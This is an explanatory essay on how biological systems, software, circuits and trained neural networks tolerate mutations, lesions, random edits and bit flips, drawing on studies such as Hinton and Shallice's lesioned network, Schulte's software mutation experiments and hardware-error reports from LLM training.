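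Digital organisms carry their mutations, so selection automatically acts on the mutated versions. Standard gradient descent computes the loss at the current weights, so it does not directly favor flat minima, however much noise someone adds to the weights later. Sharpness-aware training and evolution strategies do favor flat minima directly.

Ordinary training has some noise, however. Each step uses a small sample of the data, so its direction is partly random. A higher learning rate makes these random movements larger, so it could act like a mutation rate. This would fit the finding that some language models become more sensitive when their learning rate falls, since a narrow minimum is a problem only if random movements keep disturbing the weights. But a training run has no competing lineages, so this is at best an analogy for why training might avoid sharp regions.

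### How robustness can help evolution

Robustness seems to reduce evolvability. An 18-letter RNA sequence has 54 single mutants. If 24 of them are neutral, meaning that they keep the original fold, only 30 could fold into something new. If only 5 are neutral, 49 could, so the less robust sequence offers more variety over one generation.

Over many generations the comparison can reverse. A robust shape usually has a larger neutral network, and sequences in distant parts of that network border on different shapes. A population drifting across the network can reach many of those shapes while most of its members keep their current shape. This requires that the network extend far, that the bordering shapes differ from place to place, and that the population have time to move.

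Greenbury and colleagues found that the clustering of similar sequences creates the neutral networks and makes mutants less likely to be useless molecules that don't fold. But it also means that neutral neighbours tend to have the same new shapes around them, so each neutral step reaches fewer new shapes than it would if shapes were scattered at random.

How a system achieves its robustness also matters. In *Degenerate neutrality creates evolvable fitness landscapes*, Whitacre and Bender (2009) simulated fleets of 32 vehicles that had to cover 16 kinds of task, with each vehicle able to do two. Redundant fleets were made up of groups of vehicles with identical abilities, while in degenerate fleets the vehicles' abilities only partly overlapped. Each mutation replaced a vehicle with one that was useless for the current tasks, and the simulation then reassigned the remaining vehicles.

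Suppose four vehicles can do tasks A or B, B or C, C or D, and D or A. If the first breaks down while doing A, the fourth can switch from D to A, the third from C to D, and so on. Spare capacity anywhere in the chain can therefore fill the gap. If instead two vehicles could do A or B and the other two could do C or D, spare capacity in one pair couldn't cover a breakdown in the other.

Whitacre and Bender counted the different outcomes reachable by one mutation from the neutral network. Degenerate fleets could reach orders of magnitude more outcomes than redundant fleets. *Degeneracy* reports the same contrast in a companion model of genes and proteins, and finds that neither the size nor the shape of the neutral networks explains it.

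This measure of evolvability is lenient, though, because in every outcome it counts, the fleet does its present job worse. The model assumes that some of these outcomes might be useful in another setting. Gan and Isola's solution density is a stricter measure, since it counts only variants that score better on a task.

### Duplicate genes

The obvious explanation for why a cell can survive without a gene is that another gene can do the same job. In yeast, Giaever and colleagues found a similar gene elsewhere in the genome for 8.5% of the non-essential genes but only 1% of the essential ones. About 3% of genes with such a counterpart are therefore essential, compared with 20% of genes without one.

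So duplicates seem to protect yeast, but they account for little of its robustness. If the roughly 420 genes with relatives were essential as often as the rest, about 84 of them would be essential instead of 11. That difference of about 70 genes is small compared with the 4,811 that yeast can do without. It is probably an underestimate, because the project left out some genes whose near-identical copies made them hard to delete separately. But genes that persist as duplicates may have been less vital to begin with, which would make the estimate too high.

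Exact copies of a gene don't usually last. While both work, a mutation that disables one does little harm, so selection does little to remove it. Many copies decay, and others survive because they take on different functions. *E. coli* has two enzymes that catalyze the same step in making the amino acids threonine and methionine. Côté and colleagues found that in rich medium the bacterium can survive losing the gene for either enzyme, but not both. The two genes belong to different pathways, so the overlap is closer to degeneracy than to a spare copy.

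A duplicated gene is also a poor match for a repeated layer, because the two copies of the gene work in parallel, while a repeated layer processes its own output. Duplicating a gene is more like copying a neuron without halving the outgoing weights. It may double the amount of protein, just as the copied neuron doubles its contribution to the next layer.

### Damaged brains

Brains can lose function gradually or suddenly as damage increases. In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), Karl Lashley reported that rats made more errors in a maze when he removed more of their cortex, and that for difficult mazes the location of the damage hardly mattered. Critics answered that rats navigate by sight, smell and touch, so removing more cortex impairs more of these senses. Performance could then decline smoothly with the amount removed even if each area had a specific function.

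Other lesions take away one ability almost completely. In 1953 a surgeon removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison to treat his severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could not form lasting memories of new events, but his intelligence was normal and he could still learn new movements. As in a language model, the amount removed does not reliably predict the harm. A small wound in the brainstem can stop breathing, while some children who lose a whole cerebral hemisphere to surgery still learn to walk and talk.

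*Lesioning an Attractor Network* (Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice, 1991) compares a damaged neural network with patients who have deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain injury. These patients make errors of meaning, such as reading "peach" as "apricot", visual errors, such as reading "cat" as "cot", and errors of both kinds at once, such as reading "cat" as "rat". They might seem to have two injuries, one affecting how they process the look of words and one affecting how they process meaning.

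Hinton and Shallice trained a small network to turn the letters of 40 words into lists of features of their meanings. The meaning units fed into another group of units that fed back into them, so an approximate meaning would settle step by step into the nearest one the network had learned, much as a Hopfield network recalls a pattern. They then removed connections or units, or added noise to the weights, in one part of the network at a time. They counted an output as a word only if it was close to that word's meaning and clearly closer to it than to any other word's.

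A single lesion could produce all three kinds of error, whether the damage was near the letters or near the meanings. Each word has a region of starting points from which the network settles on its meaning. Words that look alike tend to start close together, and words with similar meanings end close together, so in both cases their regions lie side by side. Damage moves the boundaries between regions, so the network can settle cleanly on the meaning of a neighbouring word instead.

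The experiment therefore shows that a single injury can produce several kinds of error. It doesn't establish that people read this way, and the network's vocabulary was only 40 words, though David Plaut and Shallice later found similar errors in several other network designs. Hinton and Shallice also tested the network immediately after damaging it, while doctors often test patients weeks or years after an injury, when swelling has gone down and the patients have had time to relearn.

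### Networks that grow back

Some artificial networks can replace missing parts because they grow from instructions. In *Evolution of Robust Developmental Neural Networks*, Hampton and Adami simulated cells on a grid, each with a copy of the same small genome. The cells release proteins that spread to their neighbours, and the local mixture determines which genes are active. Active genes make a cell divide, become a particular type of neuron or grow a connection.

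The first genome was written by hand and grows a tissue that computes NAND, a logical function that is false only when both inputs are true. The tissue is arranged differently each time it grows, but it always works. Half of a grown tissue was then removed, including the central cell from which it had started. After 80 time steps, the remaining cells had filled the gap, and the new arrangement computed NAND again. Nobody had designed or selected the genome for regrowth. The rules that build the tissue respond to whatever is nearby, so they start building again when cells are missing.

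Starting from this genome, Hampton and Adami evolved two others that computed a double NAND, with three inputs and two outputs. The simpler of the two replaced the original design with a shorter one, although they had expected evolution to duplicate the existing genes and modify the copies. They say the evolved networks can also regrow, but their worked example is the handwritten network.

Regrowth is a different property from mutational robustness. The experiment destroyed cells but left the genome intact in the surviving ones, so they still had the instructions for rebuilding. A trained language model has no separate instructions for rebuilding its weights. If the weights are damaged, someone has to restore them from a backup or train the model again.

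### Why the percentages don't compare

The systems differ in almost everything that determines a percentage:

| System | What changes | What counts as working | What may have favoured robustness | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microbes | One whole gene goes missing | Growth in a chosen medium | Selection among mutated offspring, and the need to cope with stress | Cells use other genes and pathways |
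| Proteins | One amino acid | Enough activity or stability | The same, plus the physics of folding | Little within the molecule |
| Brains | An area of tissue | Behaviour and test scores | Selection for coping with injury and unreliable cells | Relearning and some rewiring, over weeks or years |
| Hampton and Adami's tissue | Cells, but not their genome | The right logical output | No selection in the handwritten version | Regrowth |
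| Language models | Weights, neurons or layers | Loss or test scores | Mostly a by-product of training, sometimes dropout or sharpness-aware training | Later components compensate at once, but lasting repair needs retraining |

Whether a system appears robust can depend entirely on the size of the unit being changed. Yeast survives about 81% of single-gene deletions in rich medium. If the effects were independent, it would survive only 13% of random ten-gene deletions (0.813¹⁰ ≈ 0.13). An experimenter who deleted ten genes at a time would report that yeast is fragile, while one who changed single letters of its DNA would find it more robust than the 81% suggests.

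Comparing equal fractions doesn't solve the problem, because there is no agreed way to say how many weights are equivalent to one gene. By the same calculation, about five in a million yeast strains would survive losing 1% of their genes (59 genes), whereas removing 1% of a language model's weights usually does little. This doesn't show that language models are more robust than yeast, since a gene specifies an entire protein, often the only one that does its job, while a weight is one of thousands that feed into a single neuron.

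## Comparison with software, circuits and machines

People usually expect an organism to survive the loss of a part and a machine to stop working. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, known for early work on nanotechnology, based an argument on this contrast in *Biological and Nanomechanical Systems: Contrasts in Evolutionary Capacity*. He wrote it for a 1987 workshop whose proceedings appeared as Langton's *Artificial Life* (1989). The argument is hard to apply to trained neural networks, because people design their architecture but not their weights.

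### Drexler's argument

Drexler later summarized the paper in a short preface, which Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* (2009) reproduces. His argument starts from the requirement that anything that evolves must regularly tolerate, and sometimes benefit from, significant structural changes that arrive without matching changes elsewhere. To tolerate a change, the system must remain competitive as well as function.

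Natural selection can't preserve a harmful change just because it would be useful after a later one. Suppose a pump would work better with a wider pipe and a wider fitting, but leaks if only one of them changes. If each change occurs independently in one copy in a million, both occur together in only one in a trillion, and selection removes the leaking pumps that have just one.

The next premise is that organisms meet this requirement, and that doing so has shaped how their parts fit together. *Evolvability* (Kirschner and Gerhart, 1998) lists redundancy, division into compartments, and "weak linkage", meaning easily changed connections between processes, among the features that matter for evolution.

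Drexler's last premise is that designed systems don't have to meet the requirement and generally don't. An engineer can change the pipe and the fitting together, and a half-finished design can be useful even if the machine it describes wouldn't work. Design can therefore produce machines that evolution can't. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote Drexler's conclusion that building a self-copying molecular machine doesn't mean building one that can evolve, which would be a separate and difficult goal.

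Freitas and Merkle consider this fragility desirable. For safety, they want small errors in a self-copying machine's design to produce machines that don't work. One option is to use a checksum, a number calculated from the machine's instructions, to detect any change in them and halt construction.

In Drexler's argument, a system must tolerate changes to evolve, but tolerance alone isn't enough. A machine with 99 idle spares tolerates most changes, but none of them improve it. A designed system that tolerates random changes therefore doesn't refute Drexler, though finding many would undermine the claim that designed systems generally can't tolerate such changes.

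That claim also depends on the standard for deciding whether something still works. In a comment on the Futurismic post, a reader objects that people count an organism as working if it survives and reproduces, but count a machine as broken if it fails at any part of its job. A fair comparison has to judge both by similar tests.

### Changing the description instead of the machine

Foresight Institute's *organic vs machine evolution* argues instead that evolution varies the genome, not the body, so only the genome has to tolerate change. Suppose a machine needs half-inch pipes instead of quarter-inch ones, along with new valves, fittings and supports. If the machine's description lists ten dimensions separately, ten mutations have to occur together, but one is enough if the description gives the pipe size once and the building process works out the rest. If each mutation has a one in a million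 chance of occurring, the chance of the full change is one in 10⁶⁰ with the first description and one in a million with the second.

The reply is right that a rigid body can have a flexible description, but its example, a highly compressed string of bits, isn't necessarily flexible. Changing one bit of an ordinary compressed file often garbles much of what follows without producing a coordinated change. A flexible description needs numbers that correspond to useful features, such as pipe size, and a building process that adjusts everything else to match.

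John von Neumann, who worked out a theory of self-reproducing machines, similarly advised that the description of a machine should list the steps for building it rather than its parts and how they fit together, according to Freitas and Merkle. Changing an early step can then alter the whole machine, while changing a late one makes a fine adjustment. Drexler's requirement still holds, but it applies to the description and the building process together. A machine built from an ordinary blueprint, with a separate dimension for every part, would still not meet it.

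A neural network's training program is the closest thing it has to a description, and its trained weights are its body. Changing the number of layers from 24 to 25 takes one edit to the program, and training then fits all the weights to the new design. Unlike the machine with half-inch pipes, the trained network also tolerates many changes made directly to its body.

### Random edits to software

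Programs often still pass their tests after a small random edit, although one wrong character can stop a program from running. Schulte and colleagues tested this on 22 programs with more than 150,000 lines of code. They copied, deleted or swapped statements or processor instructions at random, making one edit per copy of the program. They edited only code that the program's tests ran, and they counted edits that compiled to the same result only once. On average, 36.8% of the edited programs still passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

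Lenient tests explain some of this:

| Programs | Quality of the tests | Edits that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 sorting programs | Run every instruction | 26.7% |
| 4 programs from a testing benchmark | Thousands of tests per program | 29.8% |
| 14 programs in real use | Run 38% of statements on average | 43.7% |

Schulte and colleagues consider these differences small, but individual results vary widely. When they edited the processor instructions of an audio encoder, 22.1% of the edits passed with one set of tests and 72.3% with another. The two sets of tests ran different parts of the program, so the edits were also in different places.

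Researchers checked by hand 35 edited versions of a sorting program, all of which had passed its tests, and found that every version still sorted correctly. Twelve of the edits only changed the spacing of the output, ten changed internal values that didn't matter, and six added unnecessary work. For this program, the edits that passed were harmless, so better tests of sorting wouldn't have caught them.

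Harmless edits can also accumulate. Starting with a sorting program of fewer than 200 instructions, Schulte and colleagues made 250 successive edits, keeping only versions that passed the tests. The resulting programs tolerated further edits better than the original did, much as populations drift towards robust genotypes in van Nimwegen and colleagues' theory. Some of the gain may have come from useless added code, but a small gain remained when they didn't let the program grow.

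Drexler also requires that small changes occasionally be beneficial. To look for beneficial changes in software, Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs, then made 5,000 randomly edited versions of each program, all of which passed the existing tests. They then ran new tests that could detect the bugs. In eight programs, at least one version passed a test that the original failed. The edits repaired 12 of the 55 bugs, but only 207 of the 55,000 versions repaired any. Most repairs changed code some distance from the bug. Random edits can therefore improve software, although planting bugs first made improvement easier.

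In *Software is Not Fragile*, Langdon and Petke (2017) tried every simple change to the executed code of several programs. Of the changed versions that compiled, up to 89% ran without an error, and a few were improvements. Running without an error is much easier than giving the right answer, so this figure isn't comparable with 36.8%.

Programs can absorb errors because many operations discard information. A check on whether a number exceeds 100 gives the same result for 7 and 8, so an error that turns 7 into 8 goes no further. Langdon measured this in evolved programs made of deeply nested arithmetic in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (2022). Langdon replaced an intermediate value with a random one 9,743,720 times, and 99.7% of the outputs stayed the same. The chance that an error changed the output fell exponentially with its depth, between e^(−depth/3) and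 e^(−depth/5). At 15 levels down, an error would change the output between 0.7% and 5% of the time.

The effect also appears in human-written software. Langdon's *Deep Mutations have Little Impact* reports that over 53% of random edits to an image-processing program compiled and gave identical output. Almost no change more than 30 nested functions deep affected the output, except those that triggered the program's own error checks.

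A network's residual stream carries an early error forward, and the network discards most of that error only at the end, when it picks the highest-scoring token.

### Removing transistors and rewiring circuits

The Futurismic post claims that a computer's processor won't work if any part is missing. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested a nearly identical claim. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers, removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn, and checked whether the processor could still start three video games.

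| Effect of removing one transistor | Transistors | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three games start | 1,565 | 45% |
| One or two games fail | 385 | 11% |
| All three games fail | 1,560 | 44% |

The processor is therefore less fragile than the post assumes, but the test is lenient, because a game can start even if the processor would fail later or make errors in calculations the game never uses. Testing more games would probably reveal more essential transistors, just as testing yeast in more conditions reveals more useful genes.

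The processor also can't lose many transistors and still work. If removals had independent effects, it would start all three games in 20% of cases after losing two random transistors, but in only 3 of 10,000 cases after losing ten, which is 0.3% of the chip's transistors.

Jonas and Kording warn against inferring a part's function from what fails when it is removed. Removing some transistors stopped only Donkey Kong, but those transistors are not specialized for the game. Each carries out a small step, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need. The same caution applies to a neuron whose removal harms only one of a language model's skills.

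Programmable hardware gives designed systems a better chance of meeting Drexler's requirement. It consists of simple logic gates whose functions and connections an engineer can reset. In *The evolvability of programmable hardware*, Raman and Wagner (2010) treated these circuits as genotypes and each circuit's logical function as its trait. They found that circuits with the same function form large neutral networks, and that a few changes can usually convert a circuit into one with a different function. Individual circuits varied widely in how well they tolerated faults.

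*Robustness to Faults Promotes Evolvability* describes a study by Hu and colleagues of all 2²⁸ (about 268 million) possible circuits in a design with two inputs, four gates and one output. The circuits formed 16 connected neutral networks, one for each logical function that two inputs allow. Any circuit could therefore turn into any other with the same function, one change at a time, without losing that function. The most robust circuits, deep inside these networks, had the least variety among their neighbours.

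Every setting of these circuits produces a valid circuit, even if it computes the wrong function. Neural networks share this advantage, since any list of numbers is a valid set of weights. A gearbox doesn't, because a shaft that is too thick for its bearing can't go into the machine. The results for software and circuits weaken Drexler's generalization about designed systems, but they don't test it for the mechanical parts he mainly had in mind.

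### Three copies and a vote

Engineers who need robustness usually add it deliberately. A common method, triple modular redundancy, runs three copies of a component and passes their outputs to a voter, which returns the majority's answer. If each copy fails independently with probability p, the vote goes wrong when exactly two copies fail or all three do:

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3p^2-2p^3$$

If p is 1%, the vote fails about 0.03% of the time, less than a thirtieth as often as a single copy. If p is above 50%, the vote fails more often than a single copy.

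The voter is a single point of failure. If it fails with probability q, the whole system fails with probability

$$1-(1-q)(1-3p^2+2p^3)$$

With p at 1%, the results are:

| Voter fails | Whole system fails |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 0.03% |
| 0.1% of the time | 0.13% |
| 1% of the time | 1.03% |

If the voter is as unreliable as the copies, the system is slightly less reliable than a single copy. Engineers therefore keep the voter simple or use three voters as well.

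The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently. Three copies of one program contain the same bugs, and writing separate programs only partly solves this. Schulte and colleagues cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task and made related mistakes. If a tenth of all failures affect every copy at once, the system with a perfect voter fails 0.12% of the time instead of 0.03%.

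Voting among copies lets a system tolerate one change but not many. Suppose a system has three copies, each a chain of 1,000 essential parts, and a voter with ten parts. Removing one part at random is harmless 99.7% of the time, whereas removing any part from a single chain would destroy it. But the next random removal has a 67% chance of destroying the system, because it only has to hit the voter or one of the two remaining copies.

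Majority voting also suppresses improvements. If a mutation makes one copy better than the others, the other two outvote it whenever its output differs from theirs. Triple redundancy can therefore make a machine highly robust while leaving no differences in output for selection to act on.

Robustness that arises in training has nearly the opposite strengths from engineered redundancy. A trained network can lose a thousand random neurons with modest harm, and some of its random variants are better at particular tasks. But its parts have no fixed backups, so experimenters have to measure its failure probability because they can't calculate it from the design. They can miss a critical weight that is an accidental single point of failure, whereas an engineer who uses a voter to combine the outputs of redundant circuits knows where that single point of failure is.

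### Trained networks on exact hardware

A trained network normally runs on a digital computer, which is designed to compute without errors. Each circuit treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, so small disturbances disappear at every step. Many memory systems also store extra bits, commonly 8 for every 64, to find and correct any single flipped bit in the group. This requires 12.5% more storage, while keeping three copies would require 200% more.

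When a flipped bit does get through, the damage depends on which bit it is. A standard 32-bit number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 for its fraction, which sets the exact value. Flipping one bit of a weight of 0.5 can have very different effects:

| Bit flipped | New value |
| --- | --- |
| Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| First fraction bit | 0.75 |
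| Sign | −0.5 |
| Second exponent bit | About 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Top exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Most of these bit flips resemble changes that usually do little harm to a network. Flipping the last fraction bit adds a little noise, and flipping the second exponent bit in effect deletes the weight. But flipping the top exponent bit can make the weight so large that multiplying it by an ordinary signal exceeds the largest number the format can hold, which gives infinity. When the network then rescales its signals, it may divide infinity by infinity, and the meaningless result spreads to everything calculated from it.

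In a typical 32-bit weight, only one bit is this dangerous. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, it is one bit in 16, because the format shortens the fraction but keeps all eight exponent bits. Storing weights as 8-bit integers removes the problem for individual weights, since no flip can move a weight outside its normal range, but the scale shared by a group of weights may still be vulnerable.

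A simple check can combine designed and trained robustness. If a program sets any impossibly large weight to zero, it turns the worst kind of bit flip into the loss of one weight, which is almost always harmless.

Ordinary software also survives most bit flips. Shape of Code's *percolation of the impact of coding mistakes through a program* (2023) cites a study by Cho in which over 80% of flips caused by radiation had no detectable effect on a program's behaviour. The program that runs a neural network is ordinary software too. Training makes the network tolerant of changed weights, but it doesn't protect against a wrong instruction in the code that multiplies them.

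### Accidental errors in practice

The best public figures on hardware errors in AI come from training, where thousands of processors work together for weeks. Meta reported in 2024 that its Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 processors, about one every three hours, and attributed most of them to hardware. The processors work in lockstep, so one failure can stop the whole run, which engineers then restart from a saved copy. As a physical system, the training run is much more like the chain than the averaging device.

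Most of those failures were obvious, but silent data corruption, in which a processor returns a wrong result without warning, is harder to catch. Meta attributed six of the interruptions to it, or one every nine days across the whole run. That is one per roughly 400 years of work by a single processor. In 2023, Google estimated that such errors would affect the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Both figures are probably too low, because errors that nobody notices don't interrupt a run and so aren't counted.

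In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Jeffrey Ma and colleagues compared training on healthy machines with training on machines known to make silent errors. Most errors changed the gradients only slightly, but the models on faulty machines still drifted towards different weights, and some runs had spikes in their loss.

Later training steps can compensate for a slightly wrong update, but a flipped bit in a finished model's stored weights affects every answer until someone reloads the file. An error in a single calculation affects only the answer in progress. A checksum on the file detects even a flip that the network would have tolerated.
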